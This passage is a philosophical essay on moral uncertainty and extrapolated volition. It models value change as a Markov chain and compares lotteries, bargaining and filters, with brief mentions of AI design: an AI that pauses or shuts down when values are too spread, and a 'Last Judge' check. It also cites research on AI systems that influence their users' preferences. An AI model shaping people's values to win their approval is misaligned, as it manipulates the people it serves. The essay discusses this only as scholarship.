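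The case for a lottery is stronger when no compromise exists. Arbital gives the example of choosing one kind of juice for two people. If there is none they both like, you can flip a coin to decide who gets a juice they like, and pick one that the other person is lukewarm about. Random choice is harder to accept when the stakes are high. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, consider someone who is 90% confident that pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others is wrong. A lottery weighted by their confidence would have them push him 10% of the time. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

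Dividing resources in proportion to the probabilities avoids leaving the result to chance. Kaczmarek and colleagues think this is intuitively right for many charitable donations, whereas choosing by the weighted average usually means giving everything to one cause. In the health example, if each policy's effects were proportional to its budget, a 30/60/10 split would score the same as the lottery, so C would again be better for everyone.

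Division works especially badly when the projects undo each other. In one of Kaczmarek and colleagues' cases, a donor is torn between a theory on which creating more happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is wrong. If half the money goes to fertility treatment and half to contraception, the effects cancel out, and the result is worse on both theories than if all the money had gone to mosquito nets.

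### Bargaining between states

Representatives of the two theories could have agreed on the nets. Bostrom (2009) sketched a parliament to which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, add that the delegates should negotiate as if a lottery among their votes would decide the outcome, although the option with the most votes actually wins. This gives even a majority a reason to compromise. R's delegates have 60% of the seats, but they expect only 3.6 from the lottery and would get 6 from C, so they vote for C.

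*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* applies the parliament to a single person. The philosopher David Sobel objected that a person's idealized views would change over time, leaving "too many voices" to follow. The article suggests simulating versions of the person from different starting times and along different paths, then letting some of them vote and trade. The choice of members matters, because if most paths drove the person mad, a random selection would produce a mad parliament. *Aggregating moral preferences* (Adler 2016) discusses the related problem of combining the moral preferences of a community of idealized advisors.

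Kaczmarek and colleagues formalize the bargaining with the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. If the alternative to a deal is the lottery, C gives gains of 8.4 for W, 2.4 for R and 4.5 for U. Their product is about 91, and no other option or mixture of options gives a higher one.

This solution again depends on how the modeller divides the states. If we split R into two identical halves, its gain enters the product twice, and the best deal becomes a 97% chance of C and a 3% chance of B. We can prevent this by raising each gain to the power of its state's probability. But this weighting favours R even without a split, making the best deal about an 89% chance of C and an 11% chance of B.

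Newberry and Ord argue that some parliaments would choose compromises that lose under a weighted average. Suppose two states are equally likely. Option A is worth 10 and option B is worth 1 in the first state, these values are swapped in the second, and a compromise is worth 5 in both. The compromise loses under the weighted average because A and B each average 5.5. But a fair lottery between A and B would also give each side 5.5 on average, so delegates who expected a lottery if talks failed would reject the compromise too. They would accept it only if they disliked risk or expected failed talks to lead to something worse than the lottery.

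The lottery also gives power to anyone who wants to do great harm. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) describes a few fanatics who want to hurt everyone else as much as possible. Suppose they have 1% of the seats and would do harm that the others score at −100, while the others' best possible outcome scores 1. The lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to the others, so they would do better to give up everything they wanted in return for being left unharmed. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted this as sufficient reason not to start negotiations from such a lottery.

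Cederborg's remedy is to ignore a preference about a person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person approves of counting it. This could protect people from each other, but it is less clear how to apply it to one person's possible selves, because they all have preferences about the same life.

The outcome of bargaining also depends on which decisions the delegates settle together. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss an example by Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt with two equally credible theories and two choices. The first choice matters much more under one theory, and the second matters much more under the other. If the delegates consider the choices separately, they have nothing to trade, and each choice comes down to a coin toss. If they consider both together, each delegate gets the preferred option on the choice that matters most under their theory. Kaczmarek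 and colleagues suggest bundling whatever plans a person can decide on at the time.

### When scores have no common scale

The average of 5.9 assumes that a point is worth the same in every state. If a point in R were worth 2.5 points in the other states, B would average 12 and C 11.3. The transition matrix can't be used to set this exchange rate, because it records only how often people change their views.

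MacAskill and colleagues argue that such comparisons between moral theories are often meaningful. Kaczmarek and colleagues are more doubtful, because some theories only permit or forbid actions while others only rank outcomes as better or worse. It may be easier to compare the states of one person. If people in W and R care equally about their friends, for example, we could measure the other scores against how much they care about their friends. But someone who becomes devoted to rights may also come to care less about everything else, including their friends.

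A common scale lets a very unlikely state dominate the average if its scores are large enough. An irreducible chain gives every listed state a nonzero long-run probability. If a state with a probability of one in a million scored a ban on music at a billion, it would add 1,000 to that option's average and outweigh everything in the table.

If the scores have no common scale, we can still use the Nash solution. Doubling all of one state's scores doubles every product, so the same option wins. We could also rescale each state's scores to have the same variance across the options and then take the weighted average. In the example, this gives −0.63 for A, 0.07 for B and 0.56 for C.

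But rescaling makes the result depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose we add an option D that scores −100 in W and U and 0 in R. D comes last in the new averages, but including it shrinks the rescaled differences between the other options in W and U, so B now beats C.

Sometimes we know only how each state ranks the options. MacAskill and colleagues treat this as a voting problem and weight each theory's vote by its credence. People in W and R rank C second, and people in U rank it first. But B beats both A and C in head-to-head votes, because the 60% in R rank B first and their rankings don't show that they consider C nearly as good. If W and R had 45% each, C would beat either rival by 55% to 45%.

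### Holding a view and believing it true

In work on moral uncertainty, the weights are credences, meaning how strongly someone believes each theory is true. MacAskill and colleagues compare this with uncertainty about the thousandth digit of π. The digit either is or isn't a 7, so no real chance is involved, but someone who hasn't worked it out could reasonably pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7.

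The chain's 60% for R is instead the probability that the person will hold R. It would be 60% even if R were false or no moral view were true. In a comment on the article about parliaments of extrapolated selves, Yudkowsky points out that if he were a heroin addict, he would think heroin was a great idea. He doesn't want an extrapolation to treat that as a reason to give him heroin. Someone could be 90% sure of becoming an addict under certain conditions and still be almost certain that heroin would be bad for them.

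The chain's probabilities can differ from a person's credences in the running example too. R has a higher probability than W only because its holders are harder to unsettle, so someone who thought that only the persuasion of undecided people counted as evidence might give the two views equal credence. To get a credence from the chain's probabilities, we would need to know how much more often reflection leads people to a view when it is true than when it is false.

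The difference also affects the purpose of the weighted average. If the weights are credences, averaging is a hedge against being wrong. If they are probabilities of holding a view, the purpose depends on how reflection goes. When the person will eventually settle in one state, averaging resembles a bet, because only one of their possible selves will have to live with the choice. When they keep changing their mind, they will spend time in every state, so choosing a policy is more like dividing resources among several people.

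### Yudkowsky's rules for acting under spread

Yudkowsky's approach is more cautious than averaging or bargaining. He wants the AI to leave options open where humanity's future decisions are unpredictable, and wait for people to decide. If spread and muddle together are too high, the AI "does not guess". It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down in a controlled way. He later said of extrapolating a single person that if there are multiple attractors, the AI should keep satisfactory options open and not try to choose between them itself.

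He also sets a higher standard for "do this" than for "don't". In the cheesecake example, the 80% probability may not be a good reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop them from destroying existing cheesecakes. Preventing something usually rules out only a small part of the possible future, whereas making a specific thing happen rules out nearly everything else.

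Suppose we apply a rule of this kind to the health policies, adopting an option only if there is at least a 90% probability that the person would prefer it to leaving things as they are, and rejecting it if there is at least a 25% probability that they would strongly object. The rule rejects A because the person would strongly object to it in state R, and B because they would strongly object to it in state W. C passes because it scores above zero in every state. If C were not available, we would leave things as they are under this rule, even though B would have the highest weighted average.

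Option C passes because it only has to be an improvement according to the values in the different states. No option would pass if it had to be the best one in states that together hold 90% of the probability. Caution can also be harmful, because leaving things as they are during an epidemic may do more damage than an imperfect policy.

Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky says that requiring so much agreement might make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first attempt. He therefore moves the rules about agreement and influence out of the AI's initial design and treats them mainly as rules people might choose to live under afterwards.

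### Choices that change later values

So far the policy has had no effect on the chain. Suppose instead that living under B makes people more attached to rights, so that their chance of leaving R at each argument falls from 0.05 to 0.02. The long-run probabilities become 16% for W, 79% for R and 5% for U, and B's average rises from 3 to 6.3. C still averages 5.9 if it leaves the chain unchanged.

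If we judge each option by the values it would produce, B now wins, but only because it makes people more likely to approve of it. Judging by the original distribution avoids rewarding this influence, but ignores the values of the people who will live with the policy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) studies this problem for AI systems that can change their users' preferences. It compares eight definitions of alignment and finds that each tends either to cause undesirable influence or to be too cautious. Yudkowsky also saw a difficulty here, because an AI that acts on its forecast of the future changes that future. He was still trying to keep this from becoming an infinite recursion.

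An early choice can also make it harder to act on later changes of mind. Yudkowsky uses this point to argue against an AI that begins by giving every individual their own wish. He thinks people could move from a collective arrangement to an individual one but not back, so any mistake in the rules for how individuals affect each other would be permanent.

The health example shows how much we can gain by keeping a choice reversible. If we adopt C permanently, it averages 5.9 a year in the long run. If we can change the policy whenever the person changes their mind, they get 10 in W or R and 5 in U, for an average of 9.5. Being able to revise the policy therefore adds 3.6 a year, minus any loss from switching. Even if we had to do nothing for the first year to keep that ability, we would be ahead of permanent C by the end of the third.

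Waiting to make one final decision would give the same average of 9.5 if people settled permanently in W, R and U in these proportions, because we could give them what they wanted once they had settled. But if they keep changing their minds, a final decision on a randomly chosen day locks in whatever view they hold that day. The decision would be A 30% of the time, B 60% and C 10%, with a long-run average of about 1.5, much worse than adopting C at the start.

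## Whether the long-run distribution deserves authority

The health-policy example took for granted that the long-run distribution is the right thing to act on. A short argument suggests that it isn't.

1. What someone should get depends on what they value.
2. An ergodic chain approaches the same distribution from every starting state, so the person's present values have no effect on it.
3. The distribution therefore depends only on the transition probabilities.
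4. Those probabilities reflect tiredness, fashion and clever persuasion as well as insight.

If this is right, acting on the long-run distribution means ignoring the values we set out to extrapolate and giving weight to influences that have no claim on the person. As Arbital puts it, "Every improvement is a change, but not every change is an improvement". Its example is an AI that tries to learn what is right by predicting what people will think in a thousand years. By then, everyone might have accidentally blissed themselves out while trying to modify their own brains. In a Markov chain, permanent bliss would be an absorbing state, and the long-run distribution could put all its probability there.

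### Two people who start apart

The best reply is that the long-run distribution is better for not depending on a person's starting views, since the case for extrapolation was that those views contain mistakes. The distribution still depends on the transition probabilities, which describe which arguments move the person and how firmly they hold each view. These dispositions belong to the person as much as their present opinion does, and that opinion may be an accident of upbringing.

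Suppose that Ana starts in W and Ben starts in R, and that both follow the transition matrix of the running example.

| Arguments heard | Ana: W, R, U | Ben: W, R, U |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 100%, 0% |
| 10 | 59%, 29%, 12% | 14%, 77%, 9% |
| 20 | 43%, 46%, 11% | 23%, 68%, 9% |
| No limit | 30%, 60%, 10% | 30%, 60%, 10% |

If we can pay people to accept treatment, that compromise has the highest long-run average for both Ana and Ben. If the only options are compulsory treatment and a permanent ban on it, the ban has the higher average for Ben throughout. For Ana, compulsory treatment has the higher average until the nineteenth argument, when the two are almost level, and the ban has the higher average from the twentieth. If we act on the long-run distribution, Ana gets the policy she now opposes, for exactly the same reasons as Ben.

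Whether this wrongs Ana depends on why she started in W. If she absorbed it from her parents, and would have absorbed R from Ben's, the reply seems right. It seems wrong if she has spent thirty years in public health and built her life around W. But then it is hard to believe that one argument in ten would unsettle her, or that Ben would have the same transition probabilities. A commitment that deep should make her less likely to leave W. If the commitment permanently affects how she reflects, it belongs in her value state, and she and Ben would never approach the same distribution.

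So the second premise is less damaging than it looks, because people who differ deeply will rarely share a transition matrix. The fourth premise is harder to answer. We can think of the matrix as a mixture of five kinds of argument, in which strong cases for rights are twice as common as strong cases for welfare (0.10 and 0.05). If we swap those two frequencies and adjust the weak cases so that undecided people still have a 30% chance of moving each way, the long-run distribution becomes 60% W, 30% R and 10% U. Ana and Ben respond to each argument as before, but they hear the arguments in different proportions. The transition probabilities therefore depend on their surroundings as well as their dispositions, and the reply gives us no reason to defer to their surroundings.

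Chains of repeated learning raise the same doubt. When a chain converges to the learners' prior, the views that remain may only be the ones people find easy to believe.

### The same person, tired and rested

Now suppose some of Ana's changes of mind come from tiredness. Late at night she loses track of a good reason for her view and becomes undecided. In ordinary conditions, tiredness accounts for 0.04 of her probability of leaving either view. The last two columns give the average scores of the ban and the payments under each long-run distribution.

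| Ana's condition | Leaves W | Leaves R | Long-run W, R, U | Ban | Payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rested | 0.06 | 0.01 | 14%, 83%, 3% | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| Ordinary | 0.10 | 0.05 | 30%, 60%, 10% | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| Exhausted | 0.15 | 0.10 | 33%, 50%, 17% | 1.7 | 5.8 |

R leads in every row, because adding the same amount to Ana's probabilities of leaving R and W can't change which is larger. But R is six times as likely as W when she is rested and only one and a half times as likely when she is exhausted. Ordinary tiredness makes her five times as likely to leave R but less than twice as likely to leave W, so the view she holds more firmly loses more. The best policy also changes, from banning compulsory treatment if Ana is rested to paying people if she isn't, although she finds the same arguments convincing in both cases.

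This looks like a serious defect. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* holds that a pill could change your moral opinions without making the new ones correct, just as a pill could make you think there were seven apples on a table when there were six. A run of bad nights could have a similar but weaker effect on your moral opinions.

Arbital's solution is to fix the standard by the person's actual mind at a particular moment. If Ana imagines a version of herself who wants to kill people, she should judge that version by her own standard, not its. Someone who defends the long-run distribution could likewise fix Ana's transition probabilities as they are today, without recalculating them when she considers staying up all week. Losing sleep would then not change what is good for her. But today's probabilities already reflect how tired she is today, and we still need a reason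 to use them rather than the ones she would have after a good night's sleep.

### Removing changes that the person rejects

The obvious remedy is to remove the changes of mind that the person wouldn't endorse. If *e*(*x*, *y*) is the share of moves from *x* to *y* that they endorse, the filtered chain has

*P*′(*x*, *y*) = *e*(*x*, *y*)*P*(*x*, *y*)

for every pair of different states, and the person stays where they are with the remaining probability.

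Yudkowsky's proposal includes something similar. Before extrapolating one of Fred's desires, the AI would check whether Fred wants that desire included. It might also decline to extrapolate some of the ways ideas spread, such as the search for the most appealing trash-talk TV show. Arbital adds that the extrapolation should use conditions we would endorse for telling valid arguments from those that "merely change our minds". Otherwise, it might include changes of mind caused by rotating spirals of pixels that hack the brain.

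Removing Ana's tiredness gives the "rested" row of the table. This correction alone is large, raising R from 60% to 83%. It also slows the chain, increasing the relaxation time from 13.5 to about 29 arguments, because fewer moves remain.

Tiredness is an easy case because people in W and people in R would both want to remove it. Arguments are harder. Suppose people in W regard four-fifths of the arguments that lead people out of W as sophistry but accept all those that lead people out of R. Filtering out the arguments they reject lowers the probability of leaving W to 0.02. People in R make the reverse judgment, so their filter lowers the probability of leaving R to 0.01.

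| Who chooses the filter | Long-run W | Long-run R | Long-run U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| People in W | 68% | 27% | 5% |
| People in R | 9% | 88% | 3% |

If we ask Ana and Ben today, they will choose different filters and get different long-run distributions. Filtering therefore addresses the complaint that the chain's long-run distribution doesn't depend on where people start, but it also lets their present views decide which arguments against those views count. If Ana rejected every such argument, W would become absorbing and the long-run distribution would put all its probability on W.

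We could ask what filter Ana would choose after reflecting, but then we would need to know which changes to allow during that reflection. Yudkowsky accepts that this regress has to stop somewhere. He writes that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", so the programmers must choose the first procedure, and he admits that the "decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

A more modest filter would remove only changes that people in every state reject. It would exclude changes caused by tiredness or hypnotic pixels without settling any dispute between W and R. That seems worth doing, but much of the change we might attribute to fashion or persuasion would remain, because people who change their values in these ways usually endorse the change afterward.

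### Three possible targets

The alternatives to a stationary distribution are a fixed point and the distribution after a set number *n* of reflection steps. The second is μ*P*ⁿ, where μ describes where the person starts.

| | Fixed point | Stationary distribution | Distribution after *n* steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What we must specify | States, a deterministic rule and the starting state | States and transition probabilities | States, transition probabilities, the starting state and *n* |
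| Dependence on the start | Can be complete if there are several fixed points | None if the chain is ergodic | Fades as *n* grows, if the chain is ergodic |
| Sensitivity to error | Often none, but very high near the edge of a basin | High if important moves are rare | Limited by *n* |
| How to check it | Apply the rule again and try other starts | Compare long runs from different starts | Compare the forecast with people who have reflected that much |

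The third target has an advantage when some moves are too rare to measure. Suppose the true matrix is *P* but we use an estimate *Q*. If *d* is the total variation distance, then

*d*(μ*P*ⁿ, μ*Q*ⁿ) ≤ *n* × (the largest distance between matching rows of *P* and *Q*).

If people leave W with probability 0.0001 per argument and R with probability 0.00005, but we treat both views as final, the error after 100 arguments is at most one percentage point. In the long run, it is about 67 points for someone who starts in W.

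Stopping early protects us from moves that are too rare to measure, but not from larger errors about common moves. If Ana's true probability of leaving W is 0.05 and we estimate it at 0.10, we will put her chance of being in W after ten arguments at 59% when it is really 76%. The long-run error is about the same size, with an estimate of 30% and a true value of 46%.

A forecast of limited reflection is also easier to check. We could give a group of people one argument a week for a year and see whether their views ended up in the predicted proportions, but nobody can run that test for ten thousand years. The checks on the other targets can pass when something is wrong. Someone who has been brainwashed into a stable set of values is at a fixed point, and applying the rule again will leave them there. Runs from different starting states may agree because none started in or reached a view that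 people almost never leave.

Yudkowsky considers having the programmers appoint a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. This check could apply to any of these targets and could catch a gross error. But he expects that even a good future would contain things that horrify us, so a judge who rejected everything shocking would also block moral progress. Trying again after each rejection is also risky. Arbital warns that if a project needed a dozen attempts to define extrapolation, the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

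For a single person, the distribution after a fixed number of arguments, *n*, seems the best of the three. It gives their present values some weight and lets mistakes fade, and we can test it if *n* is small. But the chain gives us no basis for choosing *n*, and the choice can change the result. If the only options are the ban and compulsory treatment, Ana's result changes between the nineteenth argument and the twentieth.

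### Leaving the choice to the actual self

Someone has to choose *n*, the filter and the procedure, and one candidate is the person as they are now. *Too many cooks* (Horne, 2022) defends a view of this kind for people who think our reasons depend on our desires. Such people usually add that the desires must be informed. In an example from Bernard Williams, someone wants to drink from a glass because they think it contains gin, but it contains petrol. They have no reason to drink it, because they wouldn't want to if they knew.

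In that case more information removes an option. Many philosophers have assumed that more information will eventually leave us with a single ideal self, but Horne points out that it also adds options. Someone who has never heard of kiwi fruit, but would love it, has a reason to try it. There are also many ways to combine a person's desires into a coherent life. Horne imagines Greenie, who wants health, happiness and good relationships and has a very strong desire to protect the environment. Her ideal selves might include a marine biologist, a climate scientist, a green-tech banker and a violent eco-terrorist. All are fully informed and coherent and began from Greenie's values, but some would find each other repulsive.

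Horne argues against favouring the ideal self who is most like the actual Greenie. We idealize people because their present views are often mistaken, so closeness to those views is not a reason to prefer an ideal self. On Horne's view, each ideal self is equally Greenie, "but better". This argument supports the reply that a good extrapolation can be independent of its starting point. It also counts against choosing a small *n* merely to keep the result familiar.

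Another solution is to let the ideal selves vote. Horne thinks some voting rule could probably overcome the technical problems, and that the extreme selves would tend to lose to moderate ones. The objection is that the result would mean little to the actual person. They couldn't work out the result for themselves, and the selves who voted for the winning option might have done so for incompatible reasons. The person could hear the verdict and feel no inclination to follow it without being irrational.

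Acting on a weighted average over a stationary distribution has the same problem. Ana might learn that paying people to accept treatment scores 5.9. But she would see that it scores well in W because it protects people's health and in R because it leaves them free to refuse, and that neither is a reason all her possible selves share.

Horne's own solution treats the ideal selves as candidates for trustee. If we knew about all of them, we would choose one to be, and we should do what that one would want us to do. The trustee has full discretion and need not follow our present preferences. Horne admits that nobody could survey all their ideal selves, but thinks people do something similar when they pick a role model or turn down a job because of the person they would have to become.

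An obvious objection is that the actual self is ignorant and inconsistent, which is why we wanted an ideal self. Horne replies that the candidates have already been idealized. Each is informed and coherent, so no choice among them is irrational, and the person may choose whichever appeals to them. Greenie might even choose the eco-terrorist and feel that this was what she had been looking for all along.

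Another objection is that Greenie could commit to one ideal self and then follow another's advice without making any mistake. Horne answers that the commitment changes her. Her ideal selves next year will be idealizations of someone who has already made that choice and invested in it, so last year's alternatives are no longer available in the same form. A Markov model must therefore include her commitments in her value state.

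Horne's solution depends on the actual self making a definite choice. Horne accepts that the problem would remain if that choice were also indeterminate, as it seems it could be. For example, Greenie might choose the climate scientist on seven mornings out of ten and the marine biologist on the other three. We would then have a distribution again, and tiredness could affect it as it affected Ana's.

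Horne also expects that few people would find all their ideal selves unappealing, because each one grows out of the person's own desires. This is plausible if the ideal selves result from a modest amount of reflection, but less so in the long run of an ergodic chain, where the probability of holding each view no longer depends on the view the person started with.

Even so, the actual self could benefit from a forecast. After fifty arguments, Ana has about a 59% chance of being in R. That number alone gives her little reason to change her mind. She would benefit more from knowing which arguments usually move people from W to R, and that tiredness causes 40% of departures from W and 80% of departures from R. She could then judge the changes themselves, which she can't do from the final percentages.

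### If there is only one answer

According to Arbital, a logical constant already fixes what is right for the actual self, so the actual self does not get to choose it. Ana's 60% for R would then be, at best, evidence about what is right. Greenie could choose the wrong ideal self, just as she could miscount the apples, and a powerful enough computer could show her the mistake.

But a logical constant need not be a single value state. The running example's transition matrix determines its stationary distribution of 30%, 60% and 10%, just as two numbers determine their sum. Extrapolation could therefore have one correct result that is itself a distribution. To show that spread is only ignorance, Arbital's argument would need the further premise that a complete calculation always ends in one set of values.

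The comparison with apples does not establish this, because we get six whether we count from the left or from the right, but a person might reach different values by reading the same books in a different order. If so, a more powerful computer would only let us estimate more exactly how often each result occurs. We could define the answer as whatever most orders lead to, but that would be another choice of procedure.

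Arbital allows that extrapolated people may disagree on some questions, but says that if they seem to agree on nothing, we have probably chosen a silly way to extrapolate them. This is reasonable for whether people want to be turned into paperclips, because a method that found no agreement on that would be suspect. It is less convincing for a conflict between welfare and rights, where careful people have long disagreed and a wide distribution may be accurate.

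Yudkowsky himself doubted in 2004 that there was a grand unifying theory of what is right for people to discover. He thought it more likely that they would have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision". Horne's position is similar, except that Horne leaves the decision to people as they are, while Yudkowsky wanted it made by extrapolated versions of them.
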